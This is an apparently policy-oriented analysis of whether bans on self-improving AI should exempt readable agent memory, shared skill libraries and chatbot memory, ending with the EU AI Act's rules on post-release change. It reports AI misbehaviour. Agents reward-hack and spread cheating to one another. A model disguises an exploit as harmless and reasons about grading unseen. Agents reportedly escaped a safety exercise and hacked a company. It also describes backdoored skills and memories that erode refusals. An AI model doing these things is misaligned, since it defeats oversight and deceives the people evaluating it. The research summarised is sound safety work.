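Training data is harder to trace to its source when a model has rewritten the material. A cartridge is trained on conversations that the model made up while looking at a document, and these don't have to quote it. When Cortex adds new facts, it keeps old questions, discards the notes behind them and has the latest model answer the questions again. The new training examples can therefore include something the model learned from a discarded note.

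A rule could deal with this by labeling anything a model writes with an agent's memory in its context as coming from that memory. That label might cover nearly everything coding agents write. The labels would also have to be kept when data moves between companies. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that memory stores built with one model helped another, so a store could be valuable to a developer that had no part in creating it.

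Developers have a reason to lose such labels, so the law would have to put the burden of proof on them and treat data of unknown origin as restricted. An inspector could also plant a distinctive false fact in a memory store and later test whether the new model can reproduce it. If it could, that would be good evidence of training on the store, but a model that couldn't might still have learned other things from it.

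Approval is harder to design for a company that updates its model every five hours. Nobody can read all the data behind each version at that pace. A regulator could approve the procedure instead, with automatic tests for each new version and a person who can stop the process. But once people approve only the procedure, the system is close to updating itself from its own experience, which is what the ban was supposed to prevent.

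The rule would be hardest to enforce for models whose weights anyone can download. A firm could rent chips and train an adapter on its agent's notes, and a regulator would probably never find out. Exempting the notes would make little difference to such a firm, because it could train on its ordinary logs with just as little risk of detection.

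## Whether memory that people can read is safer to allow

If a law counts all trained numbers as weights, an exemption for memory would mainly cover text and code. The usual argument for exempting them is that people can read them, and it has four steps.

1. People can read notes and code.
2. They can check what they can read.
3. They can correct or delete anything that fails the check.
4. They can't do any of this with weights.

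On this argument, an agent that learns in a memory store deserves an exemption, but an agent that retrains itself does not.

Letta, a company that sells software for agents with memory, made this case in December 2025.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, so that a person can find out what an agent intends by reading its files. They start from an earlier estimate that implied a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI, and calculate that such agents would cut this to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more cautious assumptions. The calculation illustrates their argument but doesn't test it, because they chose the size of each reduction themselves.

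They accept that nobody can read the model inside the agent, but argue that a model with fixed weights could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret". This helps only if someone reads the memory and recognises the plan.

### What a person sees in each form of memory

The table ranks forms of memory from the easiest to read to the hardest.

| Form | What a person sees | How an inspector can check it |
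|---|---|---|
| Plain notes | Sentences | Read them |
| Code | Exact instructions, for a reader who can program | Read it and run tests |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that the search compares | Recompute them from the text |
| Stored internal states, such as caches | Much longer lists of numbers | Run the model on the text again and compare |
| Trained add-ons, such as cartridges and adapters | Numbers that nobody can recompute from a text alone | Test the agent's behaviour |

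In a survey of 124 papers, Li similarly distinguishes skills made of text or code, which people can inspect, from trained adapters, which they can only test by observing behaviour.

Code ranks below notes because a clerk who could correct a note probably can't read a script. A programmer might rank code first, since a script has an exact meaning, while the effect of a note depends on the model.

Embeddings contain no instructions, but they affect which notes the search returns. If someone replaced the embedding of one note, the agent might retrieve that note for every task, even though the stored text would be unchanged. An inspector with the original text and the same search model could detect this by recomputing the embeddings.

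Some skill folders look readable but contain files that people can't interpret. Li describes an attack called BadSkill, in which a skill has clear instructions but comes with a trained model whose weights conceal harmful behaviour. The attack worked at least 97.5% of the time, and the model still did its ordinary job well.

Even a plain sentence can be ambiguous to an inspector who sees only the memory store and not the scaffold. For example, "Send the invoice without asking" is an order if the scaffold lists it under instructions, but a warning if it appears under past mistakes.

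### Harmless notes with harmful effects

The second step of the argument, that people can check what they can read, is the weakest. A reviewer can check whether a note is true and whether it contains harmful instructions, but may still be unable to predict what the agent will do with it.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only, with the weights fixed, and then gave them harmful requests. As a control, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, to test whether a longer context alone made the agents less careful. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that each agent carried out.

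| Model | No memory | Notes from harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Some of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. But in a related test with a memory that didn't change during use, seven models became less safe on all three sets of harmful requests, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

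The researchers then examined cases where the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on the web tasks, half of these cases came from generic steps for completing tasks, and another 45% came from steps that are harmless in most settings but not in the one at hand. The notes described how to finish tasks but rarely when to stop. Agents behaved unsafely more often when they retrieved more notes at once. A reviewer who read these notes one at a time would have had good reason to approve them all.

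Reviewing combinations of notes isn't practical either. The agents in the main experiments retrieved three notes at each step. A store of 235 entries, the size the Memento-Skills library reached, contains about 2.1 million different sets of three. Most of these sets would never be retrieved, but a reviewer can't know in advance which ones will be.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports larger effects. A coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it built up a memory of strategies from ordinary programming work, and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat the memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

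In another of the study's experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds and then suddenly stopped. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. A reviewer might have caught this lesson because it was wrong for the business. But an accuracy check would have found no problem, because the memory of the refund was accurate.

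An operator therefore has to test the agent with the whole memory store in place to learn how the store affects it, just as developers test new weights. Repeating the test without a suspicious note is still much quicker than retraining a model.

### Reviewing public skill collections

The best evidence on how well people and software can review memory comes from public collections of skills. These are a harsher test than one firm's private notes because strangers write the entries, including some criminals. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that an installed skill runs inside the agent's existing session, with whatever files, network access and passwords the agent already has.

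Vulnerabilities are common in skills, but confirmed malice is much rarer. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for skills with only instructions. Li cites a study that confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious by watching how they behaved. However, Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a single marketplace, 677 of them from one account.

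Automatic scanners disagree about which skills are dangerous. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the results of several scanners. The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and marketplace. Five scanners had all checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33.

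Most of the alarms were probably false. The researchers took 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged and had a language model compare each skill with the software project it came from. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. Two people also inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all harmless. This doesn't prove that the other skills were safe, since a careful attacker could build a respectable-looking project around a bad skill. *Beyond Maliciousness* also points out that a skill with risky powers may need them for its job.

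Conventional malware scanners can miss harmful written instructions. Jiang and colleagues report that one scanner failed to flag harmful skills because their text was ordinary language and each command looked normal on its own.

People do better, but they need help. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that exposed passwords, access keys and similar secrets. They used software to narrow 17,022 skills to 3,156, of which 1,427 behaved suspiciously when run in a closed test environment. Three security researchers reviewed all 1,427 and mostly agreed with each other, clearing 907 and confirming leaks in 520. Carelessness was the cause in 84% of the confirmed cases.

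In 76.3% of those cases, the leak showed up only when the researchers considered the skill's text and code together. If a law assigned notes to one reviewer and scripts to another, the reviewers could miss most such problems. The researchers also ran the skills rather than relying on reading alone.

Skills in specialised fields are even harder to review. Li cites an audit of 75 medical research skills in which the agreement between an automatic review and experts was 0.449, where 1 would be perfect. Agents may also be poor at vetting what they adopt. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of outside tools with hidden malicious code, though all six models are now old.

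### How many reviewers it would take

The number of people needed to read every new entry is

R = E × m / T

where E is the number of entries a day, m is the minutes spent on each and T is the minutes a reviewer can read in a day. The table assumes six hours of reading, so T is 360. The two middle rows use Li's figure of 100 to 1,000 edits a day for a fast-changing library, and the other numbers are invented.

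| Setting | Entries a day | Minutes per entry | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's invoice agent | 3 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Fast-changing skill library, low end | 100 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Fast-changing skill library, high end | 1,000 | 5 | 13.9 |
| Provider with 10,000 agents, 20 notes each | 200,000 | 2 | 1,111 |

The clerk at the invoicing firm would need only a few minutes to read everything the agent writes. A large provider would need a department of readers, even with one reader per entry instead of the three that Chen and colleagues used.

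Software could read every entry first and pass on only those that look wrong. Suppose a busy library receives 1,000 entries a day, 10 of them harmful, and the provider uses a detector as accurate as the one in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. That detector found 82.5% of the flawed skills in a sample of 200 that people had labelled, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were in fact flawed. If about a quarter of the sample was flawed, as in the full survey, the detector wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the sound skills.

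On an average day it would then flag about 8 of the 10 harmful entries and 44 harmless ones. One person could review all 52 in under four and a half hours. The computing would be cheap, since the project-level check by Holzbauer and colleagues cost about one cent per skill. But nearly two harmful entries a day would get through, or more than 600 a year. About five in six alarms would also be false, which would make it tempting for the reviewer to approve entries without reading them closely.

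Jiang and colleagues argue that human evaluation of skills doesn't scale and recommend automatic tests of outcomes instead. Such tests work well for checking whether a skill does its job, but they are less useful for safety, because a script that sends an invoice and also copies the firm's passwords would pass a test of whether the invoice was sent.

### Correcting and deleting entries

The third step of the argument is stronger. Since February 2026, Letta has offered memory based on git, a system programmers use to track changes to files. An operator can use it to list every change since a given date, compare the old and new wording, and restore any earlier version.

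Jiang and colleagues also recommend that authors sign each skill cryptographically, which shows who wrote it and whether anyone has altered it since, and that users stay on a fixed version so that a bad update can't spread automatically. These measures guard against a weakness that Holzbauer and colleagues found in 121 listed skills, which pointed to seven abandoned projects whose addresses a stranger could have taken over. Users might then have received a different text from the one a reviewer had approved.

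Developers can sign and store versions of weights as well as notes. But a signature on weights covers the whole file, and comparing two versions produces a very long list of changed numbers that doesn't show what the model learned. A signed note has an author and a date, and a person can read it and dispute what it says.

Deleting a note is harder once its contents have been copied. After developers removed exposed secrets from their own skills, Chen and colleagues still found the same secrets in more than 50 independent copies. An agent can also spread a lesson within its own store, for example by writing a script based on a note, and the script keeps running if the operator deletes only the note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that when experience becomes a strategy or a callable procedure, its origin, authority, scope and ease of reversal can change.

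### Removing knowledge from weights

The fourth step is that people can't do the same with weights, which is still mostly true in 2026. Researchers call the removal of knowledge from a trained model unlearning. The exact method is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, but *DurableUn* (2026) describes this as prohibitive for large language models. Researchers instead adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers.

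Companies often quantize a model before putting it into use, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains how this can bring back knowledge that unlearning had removed. In an invented example, unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.3, which erases the change.

*DurableUn* found that storing a model's weights in 8 bits did not undo unlearning, but that storing them in 4 bits could restore the knowledge the model was meant to forget. A model could therefore pass a test for having forgotten someone's personal data and still reveal that data when it is deployed with 4-bit weights. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, treats such a recovery as evidence that an earlier assessment overstated how much the model had forgotten.

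Newer unlearning methods hold up better when the model is compressed. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that forgetting lasts much better when the method is designed for the later rounding. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit storage brought back no knowledge of a set of books, but the model's knowledge score on news articles it should have forgotten rose by about 9 points, to 29. Compression can therefore still bring back some unlearned knowledge, which doesn't happen with a deleted note.

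### Reading a model's internal states

Progress in reading models has been more striking. As a model works through an input, it produces lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have trained other models to describe these in words. One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts. The first turns an activation h into a description z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from z alone. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

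|h − ĥ|²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important makes ĥ a poor match.

Developers now use this tool to check models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers used it during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases where the model appeared to reason about how its work would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In another audit, the tool described parts of a model's software exploit as deliberately made to look harmless.

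These findings also weaken the case for readable memory. If a model can reason about something without writing it down, and can write code meant to look harmless, it could presumably also leave its reasoning out of a memory store or write entries meant to look harmless. The plan that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect people to find might be in the files without anyone recognising it.

The descriptions aren't reliable enough to settle such cases. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the training does not directly reward faithful explanations, and unsupported claims remain a problem. Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, have similar faults. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list made-up and vague answers among the faults, and their changes improved the oracles' abilities only marginally.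 *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that miss particular concepts.

Results can also depend heavily on which layer of the model the oracle reads. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), one oracle had to identify which of 20 secret words a model was concealing. It was right 41% of the time when it read one layer and 6% when it read another, barely better than guessing.

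Both kinds of tool show what a model computes for a particular input. An inspector can search a whole memory store for the word "refund", but to learn how a model treats refunds, the inspector has to think of the right input first. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends the method to differences between activations, which might eventually give developers something like the list of changes they see when a text file is edited. Inspectors could also use these tools on memory by examining a model's activations while it reads a note.

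### What an exemption based on readability would require

An exempt store could contain only plain text and code, plus embeddings and caches that an inspector can recompute from them. Encrypted entries and skills that come with their own trained models would lose the exemption.

The operator would also need complete logs. Holzbauer and colleagues could dismiss most alarms only because they looked at the project around each skill. To assess a note that an agent wrote itself in the same way, the operator would need a record of the task it came from, the feedback the agent received and any earlier entries it used. The logs should also show which entries the agent retrieved together before each action, since notes that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination.

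Someone must be able to refuse an entry before the agent uses it. Jiang and colleagues propose four levels of trust that could be used for this. At the lowest level, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it can read the instructions, and at the third, it can act on them with approval or inside a restricted environment. It can act alone only at the highest level. A new entry could start low and move up as it proves reliable, and a single safety violation would move it back down.

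Under such a rule, the agent could learn only as fast as people can review its new entries. At five minutes an entry, one reviewer can handle 72 a day, and a law could cap the agent's daily additions at that number. Agents that can do serious damage would also need regular tests with their full memory store.

These conditions might make an exemption unnecessary under ControlAI's draft bill. The bill already leaves out AI research that a person approves at each stage, which might include memory that a reviewer has approved entry by entry. Readability makes that approval possible but can't replace it. The invoicing firm could easily accept a rule requiring this approval, because its clerk has only three notes a day to read. A company whose agents rewrite thousands of skills overnight would have to slow the agents down or hire reviewers.

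## Chatbot memory for one user and learning shared across many

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all save information about their users, and each user can read and correct at least part of it, as the invoicing firm's clerk does with the agent's notes. A ban on self-improving AI that covered this feature would affect many people and probably prevent very little harm. A legislator might therefore exempt memory that serves one user and restrict learning that passes from one user to others.

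### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude remember

ChatGPT has two versions of memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The older version is a list of facts that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it saved unprompted. The newer version is a summary that ChatGPT keeps updating from past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a similar mix of saved instructions and insights from earlier chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves facts under separate topics during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude uses the new date in the next conversation.

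The table covers personal accounts as of late 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave things out, or the older list | An editable summary | Every topic, as a short file |
| What happens when the user deletes a chat | A saved memory made from it may remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers | Memories made from it remain |
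| What the company may train on | Chats and remembered information, if "Improve the model for everyone" is on | Saved activity, if "Keep activity" is on | Chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it |

Only Anthropic promises that users can see everything its chatbot remembers about them. OpenAI warns that the sources ChatGPT lists under an answer may not include everything that shaped the answer. A user can tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, but this doesn't delete the information. Premise 3, that people can read the memory, is therefore only partly true of ChatGPT.

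To delete a fact from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file that repeats it. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

Training policies matter most for a ban, because training is how one person's memory could affect everyone else's chatbot. OpenAI explicitly includes remembered information in the data it may use for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* covers entire conversations but doesn't mention memory entries, so it is unclear whether the company would train on a memory that Claude had used in a conversation. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out doesn't remove a user's data from finished models or from training that has already started.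 Google also makes anonymised data from chats to improve its services, and users can't control this through their Gemini settings.

### Would the bans cover chatbot memory?

A chatbot that saves a fact about its user does the same thing as the invoice agent in version (a), so the ban texts are unclear about it in the same places. The IDAIS red line, for example, requires explicit human approval before an AI system improves itself. In Europe, Google relies on the user's consent for Gemini's memory, which comes close to explicit approval. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, which is hardly explicit approval.

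The IDAIS statement doesn't distinguish between a chatbot improving itself and improving its service to one user. A company could sensibly read the statement as covering only the first, so that a chatbot that learns a user's job title has not improved itself.

The early summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar is easier to apply. It defines superintelligence as matching people across a broad range of tasks, or as being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Remembering that a user is vegetarian does not bring a chatbot closer to meeting either part of that definition.

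ControlAI's draft bill could cause more trouble for chatbot memory, because human manipulation is one of its four listed skills. A chatbot that knows a user's health worries and politics might be better at manipulating that user. Claude saves such information only if the user turns on a separate setting, whereas Google says Gemini's memory may use sensitive information from past chats. The draft restricts activities designed to improve a listed skill, so ordinary chatbot memory would probably be lawful. A company that designed a memory to make its sales chatbot more persuasive would have a weaker defence.

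### Knowing more and being able to do more

Chatbot memory seems harmless largely because it gives the chatbot information about a user without adding to its abilities. One test of whether an entry adds abilities is whether it would help the same model with a stranger's work. The following entries are invented examples of what a programmer's chatbot might save.

| Saved entry | Whose work it would help |
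|---|---|
| "Prefers short functions and British spelling" | Only this user's |
| "This project's tests fail unless the database is running" | Anyone's on the same project |
| "If a database update hangs, stop the background jobs first" | Anyone's with the same database software |
| A script that stops the jobs, runs the update and restarts them | Anyone's with the same database software |

The entry about short functions records a preference and gives the chatbot no new ability. The entry about the project's tests may let the chatbot check its own code for the first time, even though it looks like another plain fact about the user's work. The investment-fund task in SkillsBench suggests that a model that can already do each step of a task can still fail because it lacks one fact, and succeed once it has it.

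Commercial chatbots save both kinds of entry together. Claude's memory can include "technical preferences and coding style" as well as project details. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a user who explains once how a team defines its business metrics. Claude Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks, then uses those definitions in every quarterly review.

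Gemini can store something closer to the script. When it uses a remote computer for a task, it saves and runs text files and code, and Google uses this data to make later tasks easier. An exemption for "chatbot memory" would therefore cover some stored code unless the law excluded it.

The distinction between knowing and doing therefore works for preferences but not for a coding workflow. Checking who receives an entry is easier than deciding whether it adds an ability. The advice about hanging updates may help one programmer a little every week. If the provider copied that advice to every account, it would improve the system for everyone who uses that database software.

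### How one user's experience reaches others

In pooled learning, one agent's or user's experience changes how the system behaves for others. This can happen through shared skill libraries, shared team memory, training on many users' data or federated learning.

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared skill library that updates itself every night. During the day, agents work for separate users and upload a record of each session. At night, another agent groups the sessions by the skills they used and compares the successes with the failures. Suppose agents at 40 firms used the same invoice script and six of the agents failed, all on portals set to Danish. The comparison would point to the fault, which a single firm's records might not reveal.

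The agent can then revise a skill, create a new one or leave the library unchanged. The system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a model judges which did better. The winning version reaches every user's agent the next day. Users don't see this process, and no person approves the changes.

The researchers tested the system with eight simulated users over six days. Scores on four kinds of task rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, but some of this is probably noise. On search tasks, the score rose from 22.7% to 34.5%, and 4.5 points of that gain appeared after a night when the system had retested its existing skills and changed nothing. The whole 8-point gain on safety tasks also appeared after such a night. The researchers didn't compare the system with agents that learned only from their own users, so the experiment can't show how much pooling added.

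In a smaller test, such a library helped agents more with missing details than with judgement. Their success rate at saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% after one update, because it gave them details of their environment that they had lacked, such as where the file should go. Working out deadlines, which depended more on judgement, improved by only 6.9 points.

Companies can also share memory within a team. In Anthropic's hosted service, a company might have one store that all its agents can read but not change, plus a store for each user that agents can also write to. A log records which agent and session each memory came from. A background job that Anthropic calls "dreaming" looks across sessions for patterns that a single agent would miss, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. It can update the memory automatically or wait for a person to review the changes. Rakuten, a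 Japanese online retailer, reports that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how Rakuten measured this.

Training a model on many users' data, as Cursor does with Composer, spreads lessons between users through the weights. In ordinary federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a server combines. *FederatedSkill* (2026) applies the same idea to skills. Each user's agent analyzes its own records and uploads only a "skill patch", a list of entries to add, edit or delete. An agent on the server then adapts the pooled skills to each user, because a single library would work badly for some of them.

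Federated learning protects privacy better than uploading full records, but it still pools learning across users. The legal test should be whether one user's experience has changed what another user's agent does. A test based only on whether a user's data had left the device would miss federated learning.

### Why pooling matters for a ban

Pooling gives a system much more experience to learn from. Suppose a fault on the portal affects one invoice in 10,000. A firm that sends 20 invoices a day would run into it about once every 500 working days, so its agent might need two years to learn about it. A thousand such firms would together run into it twice a day, so agents with a shared library could learn about it in one morning.

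Errors spread just as quickly. If a faulty update to the script spoils one invoice in 100, a single firm loses one invoice every five days, but the firms sharing the library together lose 200 on the first day, possibly before anyone has traced the fault. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) notes that systems like SkillClaw depend on both the quality of updates and control over how they spread. However, the provider of a shared library can restore the old version for everyone at once, whereas a thousand separate libraries with the same fault would each need repair.

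Pooling also makes it harder to find a person who approved a change. When a user tells a chatbot to remember something, that user has clearly approved the change. In SkillClaw, the firms whose sessions led to a new skill don't know they contributed, and the firms that receive it don't know anything changed. The provider approved only the procedure. That might not satisfy the IDAIS red line, or ControlAI's requirement that a person approve each material stage of automated AI research.

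### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that cheated made its program pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer it required.

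Agents in teams could open a shared file with the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The cheating rate was 7% among agents working alone, 4% among those that saw only honest work, and 94% among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, whose weights never changed.

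How often agents cheated without seeing a cheat varied between experiments. In one where Vaid planted the cheats, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. This seems to be partly because agents took acceptance as permission. When agents working alone read that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it.

Rejecting a cheat only partly kept later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

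Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds of spread, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

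These are strong results about agents that can see one another's current work, and they support premise 6, that the behaviour of the whole agent matters. A safety test of a single agent would have missed most of the cheating.

They provide much less evidence about stored memory. The shared file held recent code for the same problem, while a memory store usually holds lessons from older tasks. Vaid came closer to testing memory by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

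So the notes passed on little of the habit in this test. A shared skill library could pass on more, because it distributes the accepted work itself. SkillClaw doesn't send out rejected updates, which should help, but its judge might accept a skill that produced good results by cheating. Vaid calls the lasting effect of a cheat in shared memory an open question.

A limit on pooled memory also wouldn't stop agents from coordinating during a task, because agents that can message each other directly don't need a lasting memory to coordinate. When Sanders announced his bill, he referred to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers to their assignment. They acknowledged to one another that they were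 breaking their instructions.

### Drawing a line around one user

A per-user rule would exempt learning that affects only the agents of the person it came from, and restrict any learning that reaches other people's agents. It turns premise 5, that the learning stays local, into a condition. The rule would exempt most chatbot memory but cover SkillClaw and FederatedSkill, and nobody would have to separate notes from code or facts from abilities. The main difficulty is deciding who counts as one user.

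Even in a company with 50,000 staff, some workplace memory is clearly personal. Gemini Enterprise builds a separate memory of each worker's needs and work patterns, according to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*. In Claude's business plans, the account's owner can turn memory on for the organisation but can't read an employee's memories.

A store shared by the whole company is harder to classify. If the law treats the company as one user because it signed one contract, the experience of 50,000 people could go into a single store without restriction, compared with eight people in the SkillClaw experiment. But if every employee counts as a separate user, two clerks who share a note about the "Release" button are pooling their agents' learning and might need a licence.

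A better rule would exempt small teams and require a named person to approve entries in larger shared stores. Anthropic's hosted service already has the permissions this needs. Agents could have write access to their own user's store and read-only access to the company's, and a person would decide which entries to move to the company's store.

A single programmer can now run a large group of agents, and the per-user rule would let them share everything. Vaid's networks of 256 agents would all be exempt if one person owned them. One user's agents could also gather as much experience as the agents of a thousand small firms, so the rule would not limit how much experience is shared.

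The owner can be held responsible for what the agents do, but can't realistically approve everything they learn. If each agent writes 20 notes a day and each note takes two minutes to read, the owner would need about 111 reviewers, each reading for six hours a day. The agents could also harm people who never agreed to their use, for example if they get better at breaking into computers. The exemption should therefore limit the number of agents that share a store, as well as the number of people.

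Suppose a freelancer's agent writes a good script for the portal and the freelancer publishes it as a public skill. Within a day, a script that began as one user's memory may be part of thousands of other agents. This happens without any company pooling data, and the freelancer may never learn who installed the script. Ordinary memories can move between agents in the same way, since Claude's users can export their memory and import memories from other AI services.

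Banning publication would be excessive, because AI now writes a lot of the ordinary software that people share. Requiring a person's approval before installation is more practical. If the invoicing firm's clerk reads the script and chooses to install it, a person has decided whether one agent's lesson should affect another agent's behaviour. If the firm's agent finds and installs the script unprompted, or automatically accepts every later update, the result is close to SkillClaw without a central provider. The rule would then have to apply to the firm, since the freelancer doesn't control the firm's agent.

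## How existing law treats products that learn after release

Product regulators already have to decide when a change to an approved product requires a new assessment. They look at whether the product still does what it was assessed for, well and safely enough, and their rules rarely depend on which component changed. A self-modification ban could use the same test, although the existing rules mostly concern products with one narrow job.

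### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*). Because of the word "may", the Act covers systems whether or not they learn after release.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI that keeps certain regulated products safe. Before release, the system's provider, usually its developer, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

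These rules are not yet in effect as of December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks up the Act's text, shows that the main provisions on change after release stayed the same.

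Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

The invoice agent isn't high-risk, so this example uses a hiring tool instead. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series.) If the retailer also uses the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, these changes together probably amount to a substantial modification.

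CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify, such as the retailer retraining the tool every year on recent applications or the vendor replacing the underlying language model with a newer one. The retailer might also adjust the scoring in the tool's settings, which could change the risks without changing any code or training data.

Memory could have the same effect. Suppose the tool's weights stay fixed, but after several managers reject applicants, it saves the note "Rank people with gaps in their work history lower." The note could disadvantage women who took maternity leave. If such notes weren't foreseen in the assessment, this one could be a substantial modification, because it affects how the tool treats different groups.

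CERRE lists new model training, new data sources, new instructions and "agent scaffolding" among the changes that might affect compliance. Recital 128, in the explanatory text of the EU AI Act, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a change. An agent that rewrote its own retrieval code could therefore need a new assessment even if its model stayed the same.

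The Act treats notes and training examples differently in one respect. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and input data as data from which the system produces an output. A note that the scaffold retrieves is input data, so the Act's quality rules for training data don't seem to apply to it unless someone later trains on it.

Article 15(4) partly fills this gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the input for future operations. A memory store fits this description well. For example, the hiring tool ranks an applicant low, a manager follows the ranking, and the tool saves the rejection as evidence that such applicants are unsuitable. The tool then relies on that note in its next ranking.

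### Changes planned in advance

The EU AI Act doesn't require a new assessment every time a system learns something. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A frozen-weight agent with a memory store seems to fit that description just as well as a model that retrains itself.

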